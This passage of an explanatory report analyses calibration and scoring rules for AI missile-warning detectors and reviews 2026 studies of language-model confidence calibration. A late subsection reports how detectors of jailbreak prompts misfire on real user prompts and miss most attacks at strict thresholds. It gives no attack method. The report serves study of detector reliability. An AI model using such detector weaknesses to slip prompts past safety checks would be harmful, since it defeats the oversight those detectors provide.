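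The benchmark does not help against the opposite error. A detector that always gives zero has a Brier score only 4 parts in 10 trillion worse than the base-rate forecaster's. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) showed in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* that, on average, a forecast of zero gets a better Brier score than any forecast more than twice the true probability. In the running example, a detector that always gives zero would beat one that always gives 1 in 500,000, which is only about three times too high.

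Jewson (2004) uses a similar example in *The problem with the Brier score* to argue that meteorologists should abandon the measure. If an event has a 1 in 1,000 chance, the Brier score ranks a forecast of zero above a forecast of 1 in 400, even though a forecast of zero means the event is impossible. The score is still proper, because the true probability scores better than either forecast. But it can rank wrong forecasts badly, and every forecast of nuclear attack is likely to be wrong by some factor.

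A fault confined to the alarms is more realistic than a detector that gives the same number every time. Suppose a detector assigns a 90% probability to every attack and to one benign event in 10,000, and zero to everything else. Its AUROC is 0.99995, its expected calibration error 0.00009 and its Brier score 0.00008. Yet it would raise a false 90% warning about every six years, and only 0.6% of its 90% warnings would be real. The calibration error is very large for the warnings somebody would act on, but it barely changes the average because so few events are affected.

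Tests of language models can also hide errors in the alarms. They usually measure a model's confidence in its own answer, whatever the answer is, so "no attack, 99% sure" and "attack, 99% sure" go into the same bin. If a model gives a million correct answers of the first kind and 100 false alarms of the second, the bin is 99.99% accurate and the model appears slightly underconfident. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) distinguishes this "confidence calibration" from calibration for each class separately. Warning systems need calibration for each class, which is stricter, with the attack probabilities in separate bins.

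When a test mixes common and rare events, the overall score can also hide how well a forecaster predicts the rare ones. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a test with 50 questions about events with a 50% base rate and 50 about events with a 5% base rate. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the common ones gets a Brier score of about 0.125. One who knows nothing about the rare events but is moderately good at the common ones gets a better (lower) score of about 0.1. The Pentagon's planned fusion software would cover many kinds of space and missile threats, so a single score for all its alerts would mostly reflect the routine ones.

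One possible remedy is to average the squared errors for attacks and benign events separately. Prati and Johari (2026), in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, prove that these two averages do not change with the base rate, while the ordinary Brier score does. For the constant 1% detector, the average is 0.98 for attacks, close to the worst possible value of 1, and 0.0001 for benign events. The high error on attacks shows that the detector recognises none of them. The two averages do not show that 1% is too high, because that depends on the base rate, which they leave out.

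### Scores built for small probabilities

The logarithmic score compares probabilities by their ratio. Written as a penalty, it is:

- −ln(p) if the event was an attack
- −ln(1 − p) if it was benign

Halving the probability given to a real attack adds 0.69 to the penalty, whether the change is from 10% to 5% or from one in a million to one in two million. The table compares four detectors, each of which gives every event the same probability. The scores are long-run averages per event in the running example, so they include the rare attack.

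| Probability given to every event | Expected calibration error | Brier score | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (16,000 times too high) | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 1 in 1,622,000 (correct) | 0 | 0.0000006 | 0.0000094 |
| 1 in a billion (600 times too low) | 0.0000006 | 0.0000006 | 0.0000128 |
| Zero | 0.0000006 | 0.0000006 | infinite |

The last three detectors have nearly the same Brier score, but the logarithmic penalty is 35% higher for the detector that gives 1 in a billion than for the correct one. It is infinite for the detector that gives zero, because a single attack would prove it wrong. *Probabilistic forecasts of extreme heatwaves using convolutional neural networks* (2022) prefers the logarithmic score for rare events for the same reason. It also rescales the score so that a constant base-rate forecast gets 0 and no forecast can exceed 1. On that scale, the 1% detector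 gets about −1,000.

These differences appear only if the record includes an attack. If every event was benign, the detector that gave the lowest probabilities gets the lowest logarithmic penalty, and one that always gives zero gets a perfect score. Such a record can therefore show that a detector overstates the danger, but not that it understates it. Overstatement shows up quickly. If every event had a 1% chance of being an attack, the probability of a year of 1,622 events without an attack would be about 1 in 12 million.

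The infinite penalty is also awkward in practice. If a detector assigns zero probability to a single attack, its score can never recover, however well it does otherwise. The same happens if it assigns zero to a benign event that is mislabelled as an attack. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* shows that when some outcomes are mislabelled, a forecaster can improve its logarithmic score by avoiding extreme probabilities, even when those probabilities are correct.

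Designers sometimes set a floor on probabilities to prevent infinite penalties, but this causes a problem for rare events. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training language models to forecast, considers a score that treats any probability below 0.001 given to the actual outcome as 0.001, and proves that this score is no longer proper. In the running example, the true probability of an attack is about 1,600 times smaller than that floor. A forecast of zero would receive the same penalty as a forecast of the true probability if an attack came, and a slightly smaller penalty on every day without one, so training on this score would teach a model to forecast zero.

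In July 2026, Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, proposed a scoring rule that stays finite at zero without losing the comparison by ratio. They designed it for estimates of how often a language model produces some rare output, with true probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. If q is the true probability and p the estimate, the penalty is:

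penalty = ∫ from q to p of (t − q) × (t + ε)^(−α) dt

The integral adds up the distance from the truth over every probability t between the truth and the estimate, with extra weight on small values of t. The tiny constant ε keeps that weight finite when t is zero. The exponent α sets how heavily the rule penalises underestimates relative to overestimates. With α = 0 and no ε, the rule is half the ordinary squared error. At α = 1.5 it penalises both kinds of error equally, and above that it penalises underestimates more. Parulekar and Liu then multiply the result by q^(α − 2), so that a tenfold error receives about the same penalty however rare the event is.

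The choice of α matters a great deal. The table gives the penalties for three values, leaving out the small effect of ε.

| Error | α = 1.5 | α = 2 | α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 | 0.41 |
| Ten times too low | 3.0 | 6.7 | 40.5 |
| 16,000 times too high (always 1%) | 251 | 8.7 | 0.50 |

Parulekar and Liu suggest an α of 1.5 for neutral comparisons and 3 to 6 for audits of catastrophic risk, where they assume that the auditor will tolerate many false alarms to avoid underestimating a danger. That assumption fails for missile warning, because a false alarm can cause the catastrophe. At α = 3, the detector that always gives 1% gets a penalty hardly larger than that of one whose probabilities are ten times too high. For missile warning, α should stay near 1.5 unless someone has decided that understating the danger is worse than overstating it, and by how much.

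Their experiments also show that the choice of α can change which method performs best. One method tended to overestimate the rarest probabilities. With α = 1.5, it did worse than their own method on two of three small models and tied on the third, but with α = 2 it did better than theirs.

The rule requires comparing each estimate with a known true probability, which isn't available for attacks. Parulekar and Liu used reference values that earlier researchers had obtained by running each model on about 4 billion random inputs. Even so, the rarest outputs appeared only about four times, which leaves an uncertainty of nearly 50%. Engineers could similarly obtain a reference value for a warning component's false-positive rate by running it on simulated benign events. Parulekar and Liu tested only models of one to four layers, far smaller than any that a warning system would use.

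### A detector calibrated at the wrong base rate

A detector can be perfectly calibrated in testing and miscalibrated in use, because calibration holds only for the base rate of the test data. A model needs many examples to learn what attacks look like, so developers may train it on half attacks and half benign events. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, describe the medical equivalent, in which a model built from a study of equal numbers of sick and healthy people is then used on the general population. Machine-learning researchers call this label shift, meaning that the share of each class changes while the events within each class look the same as before.

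The correction follows from the odds form of Bayes' rule. In training:

stated odds = training prior odds × likelihood ratio

In use, the likelihood ratio of the same evidence is the same, but the prior odds are different:

correct odds = prior odds in use × likelihood ratio

Dividing the second equation by the first removes the likelihood ratio:

correct odds = stated odds × (prior odds in use / training prior odds)

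Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved an equivalent formula, and Saerens and colleagues give a version for any number of classes. On balanced data the training prior odds are 1 to 1. If a model gives 99%, its odds are 99 to 1, which the formula converts in the running example to 99 to 1,622,000, or about 1 in 16,000.

| Stated on balanced data | Correct probability in the running example |
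|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 1.6 million |
| 99% | 1 in 16,000 |
| 99.99% | 1 in 160 |
| 99.9999% | 38% |
| 99.999993% | 90% |

The bottom rows show how much the corrected probability depends on the last few decimal places. If a model gives only whole percentages, its corrected probability can't fall between 1 in 16,000 and certainty, because 100% means infinite odds, which no correction can reduce. If a model gives 99.999993% when 99.99% would be right, the error adds at most 0.0001 to its expected calibration error on a balanced test, but it raises the corrected chance of an attack from 0.6% to 90%.

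A detector's results can be badly misleading when the base rate changes. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (Huang, Wan and Ou, 2026) examined a detector that scanned the prices of stock-index futures for jumps caused by major economic announcements. Official calendars showed which alarms were real. On days when the US central bank met, there was always an announcement, and 100% of alarms were real. On the first Fridays of the month, 82% of which had a jobs report, 91% of alarms were real. On a third set of days, about 10% of which had an inflation report, 18% of alarms were real.

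Averaging the first two results would have given an estimate of 95.5% for the third, but Bayes' rule with the third set's own base rate and hit rate gave 17.7%. The central-bank days were especially uninformative because they included no benign cases, which made the false-positive rate impossible to measure. Testing a missile detector only on simulated attacks would have the same defect.

### What the correction assumes

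The main assumption, as Elkan states it, is that only the base rate has changed. Attacks and benign events in use must each look like those in training. In the futures data this was only roughly true. The counts imply a hit rate of 90% on central-bank days but about 66% in the third set, perhaps because different announcements move prices differently. With the 90% figure, the formula would have predicted 23% instead of 18%, still far closer than 95.5%. With missiles, the training attacks are simulations, so the error could be much larger. Benign events can also change, and the correction does not account for that.

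Developers can break the assumption before the system is in use by how they choose their benign examples. Saerens and colleagues point out that the choice must depend only on the class. If developers prefer difficult examples, such as the 78 events that led American command posts to call conferences on possible threats in 1979, the base rate must be the one for events of that kind. That rate is 1 in 78,000 if every attack would also have led to a conference. A stated 99% then becomes about 1 in 790, and this figure applies only to events difficult enough to belong in the group.

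The model must also be calibrated on its training data before the correction is applied. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* warns that classifiers are often overconfident and need recalibrating first. The formula multiplies the odds by a constant, so if the model's odds are ten times too high, the corrected odds will be too.

Finally, the correction requires the new base rate, which Saerens and colleagues found a way to estimate from unlabelled data. Their procedure corrects the model's outputs using a guessed base rate, averages them to get a better guess, and repeats until the guess stops changing. In one experiment, they trained a small neural network on balanced artificial data and tested it on data where the true share of one class was 10%. The procedure estimated 14.7%, and correcting with that figure raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% achieved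 with the true share.

An error of 4.7 percentage points is harmless there, but it is about 76,000 times the base rate in the running example. For nuclear attack, the base rate has to come from outside the data, and estimates of it differ by a factor of a hundred or more. That uncertainty carries over to the corrected probability. When probabilities are small, a base rate ten times higher makes the corrected probability ten times higher.

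### When only the ranking matters

An engineer could object that most of this is irrelevant. The base-rate correction multiplies every event's odds by the same factor, so it never changes their order. If the detector ranks attacks above benign events, the warning centre can set a threshold anywhere on the raw score and ignore whether the scores are accurate probabilities. Elkan's example of naive Bayes classifiers supports this view. These classifiers treat every clue as independent of the others and tend to give probabilities too close to 0 or 1, but they usually rank cases correctly. Elkan advises their users to find by experiment the raw score that corresponds to the probability at which they want to act.

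The objection is right for some jobs. If officers have time to look at the ten most suspicious events in each shift, they need only the ranking. If their commanders will accept one unnecessary check a week, engineers can set the threshold by counting how many recorded benign events exceed each score, without needing probabilities or examples of attacks. But this sets only the rate of false alarms, so an officer who hears the alarm still does not know how likely an attack is.

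Elkan's advice to find the right raw score by experiment does not avoid calibration. Suppose officials should wake the president when the chance of an attack reaches 1%. To find the raw score at which this happens, engineers must know what share of events with that score are attacks, which amounts to calibrating the detector at one point. Without past attacks, they face the same difficulty there as in calibrating the whole scale.

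In Jewson's account, the users who need good probabilities are those who cannot specify their decision entirely in advance. Missile warning fits this description because it involves several decisions and their circumstances change. With the illustrative costs used earlier, the probability needed to justify a response ranged from 1 in a million for a second look to 91% for a launch. The same calibrated probability can be compared with each of these thresholds, whereas a raw score would need a separately tested threshold for each response and another set for a crisis, when there would be no time to run the tests.

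The stakes can also differ from one event to the next. Elkan gives the example of a bank deciding whether to approve card payments. Refusing a fraudulent payment brings a benefit of $20, refusing an honest one costs $20, approving a fraudulent one loses the whole amount, and approving an honest one earns 2%. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment if the chance of fraud is above about 15%, and a $1,000 payment if it is above about 4%. A single threshold on a ranking cannot vary with the amount in this way. A warning centre faces the same problem if it would respond differently to one apparent missile than to two hundred.

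Combining evidence also requires more than a ranking. If an officer knows only that a satellite event and a radar track are each the most suspicious of their kind that month, the officer cannot work out how likely an attack is. With a likelihood ratio for each, the officer could multiply the two, if the errors behind them are independent.

A detector could also report the likelihood ratio separately from the base rate, the remedy already mentioned for counting the same intelligence twice. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) similarly separates a medical model's output into a part that depends on the share of patients who are sick and a part that doesn't. The reported ratio would still need checking, and for attacks it could only be checked against simulations.

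## How well current models state their confidence

Researchers check an AI system's probabilities against questions with known answers, because nobody can check them against real nuclear attacks. Most of this work uses large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Researchers ask a model questions, ask how sure it is of each answer, and compare its stated confidence with how often it is right. The best models in the 2026 tests did about as well as one human volunteer, but their average errors were several percentage points, far larger than the probabilities in missile warning.

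### Questions with known answers

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 multiple-choice questions, which the researchers kept private so that no model could have trained on them. Some questions require picturing how objects move or doing precise arithmetic. Others ask for a particular word in a famous book, or for something a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. For each question, the models chose one of four answers and gave a probability, as a whole number from 0 to 100, that it was right.

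A model that guessed at random and always stated 25% confidence would get a Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best score, 0.103. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than the random guesser, even though each answered more than half the questions correctly.

A model's Brier score is more fairly compared with that of a model that is right equally often but always states its overall accuracy as its confidence. This baseline score is accuracy × (1 − accuracy), the uncertainty term in Murphy's decomposition. A random guesser is a less suitable baseline because a model can also improve its Brier score simply by knowing more answers.

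| | Answers right | Brier score | Score from always stating its overall accuracy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 83% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 71% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5 (standard effort) | 77% | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.067 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58% | 0.251 | 0.244 | 0.169 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55% | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0.344 |

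By this standard the volunteer did best, with a score about half that of the constant forecast, but one person's result is little evidence about people in general. Opus 4.6 beat its constant forecast by 43%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro beat its own by 28%. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would have done better by giving the same number every time.

Newer models from the same company were usually better calibrated. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, accuracy rose by less than two percentage points, but calibration error fell by half, from 0.141 to 0.069. An early version of the *Confidence Bench* website reported that people were far ahead of every model, so the gap has since closed. But Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest Google models tested, had the worst calibration of all.

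*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 older models, the newest from 2025, on six sets of questions. The models' average confidence was 88%, but only 79% of their answers were right. They were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern that psychologists also find in people. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 45% of the logic puzzles from a law-school entrance test, with an average confidence of 71%. OpenAI's o3 got 98% of the reading questions from a college entrance test right, with an average confidence of 76%.

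A model's calibration on one set of questions can therefore be a poor guide to its calibration on another. The calibration error of o3 ranged from 0.02 to 0.22. It was lowest on a set where the model only had to judge answers, about half of which were deliberately wrong. On the same set, Claude Sonnet 4 had an average confidence of 96%. The prompt presented each answer as the model's own, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite evidence that models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as a user's. An AI system that reviewed its own earlier warnings might have the same bias.

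One of the six sets, LifeEval, is closer to forecasting. The model receives an American's sex and a minimum age, guesses the age at death, and gives the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Official life tables supply the correct probabilities. The models gave an average probability of 34.2% for the one-year range, where the correct figure was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the twenty-year range, where it was 92.0%. They gave lower probabilities to less likely outcomes, but overestimated the unlikely ones and underestimated the likely ones.

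Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, had an average calibration error of 0.037 on LifeEval, compared with 0.150 for other models. Some models had probably memorised the life tables, but Michael and colleagues found the same tendency to overstate the chance of unlikely outcomes in answers that showed no sign of memorisation.

### Guessing by the newest models

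These tests do not include models from late 2026, such as GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 4. Some of those models have been tested on a related question, how often they guess when they don't know. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and lets models decline to answer. Scores run from −100 to 100, and zero means as many wrong answers as right ones. In the first round, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, got 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. *All evaluations*, a results page from Artificial Analysis, the firm that runs the test, now lists GPT-6 Astra at 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 43.

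The firm also calculates a "hallucination rate", which is a model's wrong answers as a share of all the questions it didn't answer correctly, including those it declined. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the results page, 67%. If its score of 43 is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, it answered about 24% of the questions wrongly, which gives a hallucination rate of about 70%.

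The hallucination rate does not measure calibration. The lowest rate on the results page, 1%, belongs to a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, and a model that declined every question would get 0%, just as a warning system that never raised an alarm would have no false alarms. A well-calibrated model can also have a high rate. If a right answer gains as much as a wrong one loses, a model should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure, and a well-calibrated model that did so would still give many wrong answers. The differences in rates do show that some models are much more likely to guess than others. An officer who asked two of them about the same ambiguous radar track might get an answer from one and "I don't know" from the other.

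### When the questions change

Developers can train a model to state more accurate probabilities. This training usually helps on unfamiliar questions too, but the remaining error is often several times larger than on familiar ones. Tests of this kind go back to *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia et al., 2019), which examined how well models' probabilities stay accurate when the data differ from what the models were trained on.

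In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained two models to state their confidence before and after working on each maths problem. The training rewarded each model for matching its first estimate to how often it solved that problem, and its second to whether that particular answer was right.

In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) had small models answer each question twice. They used agreement between the two answers as a stand-in for correctness, so they didn't need an answer key.

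In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) noticed that models grow more overconfident as training continues, so they kept the final model's probabilities close to those of an earlier version. Their figures are for the model's internal probabilities, not its stated confidence.

The table gives the expected calibration error for each method. The last column shows the error on the new questions without the method.

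| Study | Tuned on | Error on similar questions | New questions | Error on new questions | Error without the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finlay and colleagues, smaller model | Maths | 0.028 | Graduate-level science | 0.093 | 0.419 |
| | | | Trivia | 0.082 | 0.276 |
| | | | Very hard factual questions | 0.296 | 0.720 |
| The same, larger model | Maths | 0.022 | Graduate-level science | 0.025 | 0.248 |
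| | | | Trivia | 0.111 | 0.298 |
| | | | Very hard factual questions | 0.399 | 0.887 |
| Zollo and colleagues | Maths | 0.046 | Another maths set | 0.095 | 0.135 |
| | General questions | 0.119 | Another general set | 0.157 | 0.398 |
| Xie and colleagues | Easy science | 0.017 | Harder science | 0.093 | 0.183 |
| | | | Common sense | 0.125 | 0.254 |

Every method helped on every new set, but the error on similar questions did little to predict the error on different ones. In Finlay and colleagues, the larger model's error hardly changed on graduate-level science but was 18 times larger on the very hard factual questions. Smaller shifts also had an effect. When Zollo and colleagues tuned on maths problems in one group of languages and tested on another, the error was 0.076.

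Some of the increase could come from the new questions being harder to calibrate on. But when Xie and colleagues tuned the same model directly on the harder science questions, the error was 0.036, compared with 0.093 when they tuned it on the easy ones. More than half of the 0.093 error therefore came from tuning on easy questions instead of harder ones.

A correction can also make calibration worse. Zollo and colleagues tried a simpler version of their method that only rescales the probabilities a model assigns to its own words. On maths questions like those it was tuned on, this reduced the error from 0.102 to 0.045. On a different maths set, it raised the error from 0.101 to 0.140. Engineers who tested only on familiar questions would have chosen the correction without seeing this increase.

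The very hard factual questions resemble missile warning in that the outcome being predicted, a correct answer, was rare. The smaller model in Finlay and colleagues solved 78% of its maths problems but answered only 5% of these questions correctly. A forecaster who knew that and always said 5% would have had almost no calibration error. The trained model's error of 0.296 implies an average confidence of about 35%, if nearly all of the error was overconfidence. The larger model, when rewarded only for correct answers, was about 99% confident on these questions and right 5% of the time.

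This is partly the base-rate problem from the previous section. Training calibrated the model's confidence for questions it mostly answers correctly, and that confidence did not fall enough when most of its answers were wrong. Someone who knew the new success rate could correct much of the error. The models in all three studies are small, with at most 30 billion parameters, and in ffrench-Constant and colleagues' test, larger models were better calibrated than smaller ones of the same generation. The best current models may therefore be better calibrated on unfamiliar questions.

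### Numbers close to zero

In *Confidence Bench*, models could not give a probability between 0% and 1%. Michael and colleagues accepted any decimal, but most models still rounded. On LifeEval, the models without reasoning gave a multiple of 5% in 91% of their answers, and the reasoning models did so in 61%. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in only 18%, about the share expected if it used every whole percentage equally often.

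More precise confidence values can be less well calibrated. Michael and colleagues also examined the probabilities that three models assigned internally to the possible answers. Fewer than 1% of these were multiples of 5%, yet they were generally a little less well calibrated than the rounded numbers the models stated. *Testing whether LLMs know what they don’t know*, a small comparison of Claude models, found that Sonnet 4.6 used more distinct confidence values than the newer Sonnet 5 but was worse calibrated.

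In the running example, the base rate is about 6 in 10 million, or 0.00006%. A step of 1 percentage point is about 16,000 times the base rate, and a step of 5 points is about 80,000 times. Claude Opus 4.6's calibration error, 0.069, is more than 100,000 times the base rate.

That last comparison is somewhat unfair, because the error is an average over questions where the right probability was usually 25% or more, and a model's errors might be much smaller near zero. For rare events, the ratio of the stated probability to the true one matters more than the gap between them. In the LifeEval results, the models' figures were on average 3.6 times too high for outcomes with a true probability of about 10%. These tests include hardly any rarer events, so they can't show whether that factor grows as events become rarer.

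Changing the format would remove the rounding. Engineers could ask the model for odds such as "1 in 500,000", or ask only for the likelihood ratio of the evidence and let ordinary software apply the base rate. This would work only if the model's probabilities are consistent with each other. For example, a missile launch from the Pacific cannot be more probable than a missile launch from anywhere. *Rethinking LLM Confidence* tested several rules of this kind and found that models gave lower confidence to the logically easier of two questions 31% of the time. Common methods of improving calibration left these violations unchanged.

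### Forecasting real events

Forecasting an event that hasn't happened yet is different from stating confidence in a fact. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don’t Know?*, tested five models' forecasts on 300 questions from Kalshi, a US exchange where people trade on the outcomes of events. All the outcomes came after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest calibration error, 0.120, compared with 0.395 for GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting. Only one model got a better Brier score than a forecaster who always gave the base rate.

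This looks like base-rate neglect, the mistake that Meehl and Rosen noticed among clinicians, but it doesn't prove it. A model could take the base rate into account and still get the probability wrong by giving too much weight to weak evidence about each case. A direct test would give a model the same evidence several times with different base rates and check whether its answers changed as Bayes' rule requires. The problems would have to be new, since the mammogram example probably appears many times in training data.

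Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found that more capable models do worse at forecasting quantities that grow faster and faster and may then suddenly fall. They tested 29 models, up to Claude Opus 4.6. Some of the quantities came from simulated empire-building strategy games, and others were weekly measles cases in American states between 1928 and 1962. Each model forecast the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of the outcome.

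The researchers scored these ranges with the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up the Brier score over every possible threshold. It therefore penalises a forecast whose upper values are far too high, which a Brier score at one threshold can miss. They then calculated the rank correlation between models' general capability and forecast quality, where +1 means more capable models always did better and −1 means they always did worse.

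| Forecast | Shortest horizon | Longest horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy games | +0.67 | −0.42 |
| Measles cases | +0.64 | −0.41 |

More capable models detected growth better but projected it too far. Their 90% values rose with the trend, while their 10% values stayed about the same. The correlation was −0.62 in a simulated epidemic that ended when the authorities intervened. It was +0.61 for a series that grew linearly before a similar fall, so a sudden fall alone did not cause the problem.

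Which models looked better depended on the score. For the four game quantities that often fall, such as a player's treasury or territory, the correlation at the longest horizon was −0.50. When Merrill and colleagues converted the same forecasts into the probability of passing a single threshold and used the Brier score, the correlation was +0.50. A buyer using only the second result would choose the models that did worst on the first.

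The models' poor forecasts of hyperinflation do not seem to come from ignorance. Asked directly about past episodes, models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 trials. When Claude Opus 4.6 forecast Brazilian prices in the late 1980s, it noted that a currency reform could stop the inflation but still followed the trend, and its middle estimates were about seven million times too high. Telling the models what they were forecasting solved the problem for COVID-19 cases but made no difference for hyperinflation.

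The finding is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Merrill and colleagues found no such effect for influenza, which grows less explosively. They chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation data because the growth was known to have ended, although the measles data cover every usable season. Their score measures the absolute size of errors, so a few very large overestimates can dominate a model's average. A score based on ratios might rank the models differently. They ran most reasoning models at minimal effort, but the effect was stronger in a subset run at higher effort.

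High upper values improved the forecasts in the less common cases where the outcome was extreme, but made them worse in routine cases. Lowering a detector's threshold involves the same trade-off. An international crisis may follow a similar pattern, since tension can build quickly and then subside. A model that extrapolated the build-up would overstate the chance of an attack, though the tests used series of numbers, not political crises.

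### A chatbot is not a launch detector

A launch detector would be a specialised system trained on sensor data; nobody is proposing to use a chatbot. Engineers could recalibrate the detector's scores using thousands of recorded launches and benign events. We can therefore infer almost nothing about how well it would work from language models' errors on trivia.

Confidence in an answer is different from the probability of an event, although the two are easy to convert when a question has only two answers. If a model is 99% sure that there is no attack, it is giving a 1% probability of one. In early warning, the difference between 99% and 99.9999% confidence matters a great deal, and tests with a few hundred ordinary questions hardly measure it.

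Language models are more likely to be useful for the written part of the evidence. The Pentagon's planned fusion software would use intelligence reports, which these models read well. Errors of several percentage points would often be tolerable there. A model that is 88% sure a report is genuine when the right figure is 79%, a gap equal to the average that Michael and colleagues found, overstates the odds by a factor of about two. That is small compared with the likelihood ratio of 15 million that an alarm requires in the running example. Smaller gaps matter more near certainty, where a model that says 99.9% when 99% is right overstates the odds tenfold.

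The greater risk is that officials ask a model how likely an attack is before any alarm. Suppose again that a crisis raises the rate of attacks to one in ten years of crisis. The probability of an attack during a three-week crisis is then about 0.6%. A model that rounds to the nearest 5% can give only zero, which no alarm could raise, or 5%, which is almost nine times too high. If an officer starts from the correct figure, a threat assessment conference like those of 1977–1983 has about a 10% chance of being a response to a real attack. An officer who started from 5% would put that chance at about 50%.

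## False-positive rates when the data change

The calculations so far assume that a detector keeps the false-positive rate it had when engineers set its threshold. But if benign events change and start to score higher than the recorded ones used to set the threshold, a larger share of them will set off the alarm. This differs from label shift, in which only the base rate changes and the false-positive rate stays the same.

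### How a small drift acts on a strict threshold

Suppose benign scores follow a bell curve and engineers permit a false-positive rate of 5%. The threshold is then 1.645 standard deviations above the average benign score. If every benign score rises by half a standard deviation, the threshold is only 1.145 standard deviations above the new average, and the false-positive rate rises to 12.6%, 2.5 times what the engineers intended.

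In the running example, a detector that catches 90% of attacks may have a false-positive rate of 6 in 100 million, which puts the threshold at 5.29 standard deviations. The same drift lowers the threshold to 4.79, and the false-positive rate rises nearly 14-fold, to about 8 in 10 million. False alarms go from one in 10,000 years to one in about 740, and the share of alarms that are real falls from 90% to 40%.

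The increase is larger because a bell curve falls more and more steeply away from its centre. If the threshold is t standard deviations above the average and the scores drift up by δ, then for rates below about 1%:

new rate / old rate ≈ [t / (t − δ)] × e^(δt − δ²/2)

Since t is in the exponent, the same drift raises the false-positive rate by a larger factor when the threshold is stricter. The table shows this factor. In the last column, the average score stays the same, but the scores become 20% more spread out.

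| Permitted false-positive rate | Drift of half a standard deviation | Drift of one standard deviation | Scores 20% more spread out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5 | 5.2 | 1.7 |
| 1% | 3.4 | 9.2 | 2.6 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.8 | 18 | 5.0 |
| 2.6 in 10,000 (each of two independent sensors) | 5.7 | 26 | 7.4 |
| 6 in 100 million (a single detector) | 14 | 150 | 85 |

Two sensors help if only one of them drifts. A half-point drift in one sensor multiplies the pair's false alarms by 5.7, and 61% of alarms are still real. If both drift by that much, false alarms increase by a factor of about 33, and only 21% of alarms are real.

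The usual test figures would hardly change. In the single-detector case, a drift of half a standard deviation lowers the AUROC from 0.999998 to 0.999991. A downward drift is even easier to overlook because it makes false alarms rarer. If all scores, including those of attacks, fell by half a standard deviation, the hit rate would drop from 90% to 78%.

This argument assumes that benign scores follow a bell curve. If they thin out more slowly, so that each further step removes the same share of the remaining events, a given drift multiplies every small false-positive rate by the same factor. A strict threshold would then be no more sensitive to drift than a lenient one, although it would have to be much further out. Theory doesn't determine the shape of the far tail, so the measured effects of drift matter.

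### Detectors of harmful prompts

Some of the clearest measurements come from software that flags prompts written to make a chatbot break its safety rules. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested five detectors on four small open models. Four of the detectors read a language model's internal signals, and the fifth reads only the text. They set each threshold so that the detector would flag 5% of a curated set of harmless instructions, then ran the detectors on harmless prompts from real users.

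For one detector, the false-positive rate on the real prompts ranged from 11.6% to 27.2% across the four models. On a second collection of real prompts, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded 5%. The researchers had set the thresholds on only 200 prompts, but they calculated that chance variation in a sample that small would explain rates only up to about 9%. When they set the first detector's thresholds on equally small samples of real prompts, its false-positive rates were lower, so the high rates came mainly from the kind of prompt used to set the thresholds.

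If the scores followed bell curves, rates of 11.6% and 27.2% would correspond to drifts of about 0.45 and 1.04 standard deviations. Those drifts would multiply the running example's false alarms by about 11 and 175. Missile data may drift less than chatbot prompts, but a drift that looks modest at a false-positive rate of 5% could be ruinous at a rate of 6 in 100 million.

The study also shows that a detector with a high AUROC can still miss most attacks at a strict threshold. With a permitted false-positive rate of 1%, no detector based on internal signals caught more than 42% of attacks on average. The one with the highest average AUROC, 0.962, caught 17%. It would have caught about 57% if its scores for attacks and non-attacks had followed normal distributions of equal width with that AUROC.

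Hit rates could also change abruptly. On one model, the detector caught 11% of one group of attacks at a false-positive rate of 5.4%, and 100% at a rate of 7.6%. The attacks in that group had nearly identical scores, just below the threshold. Simulated missile attacks could cluster in the same way if they all came from one simulator, and a slight change in the threshold would then determine whether the detector caught nearly all of them or nearly none in a test.

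### Hijacked agents and invented references

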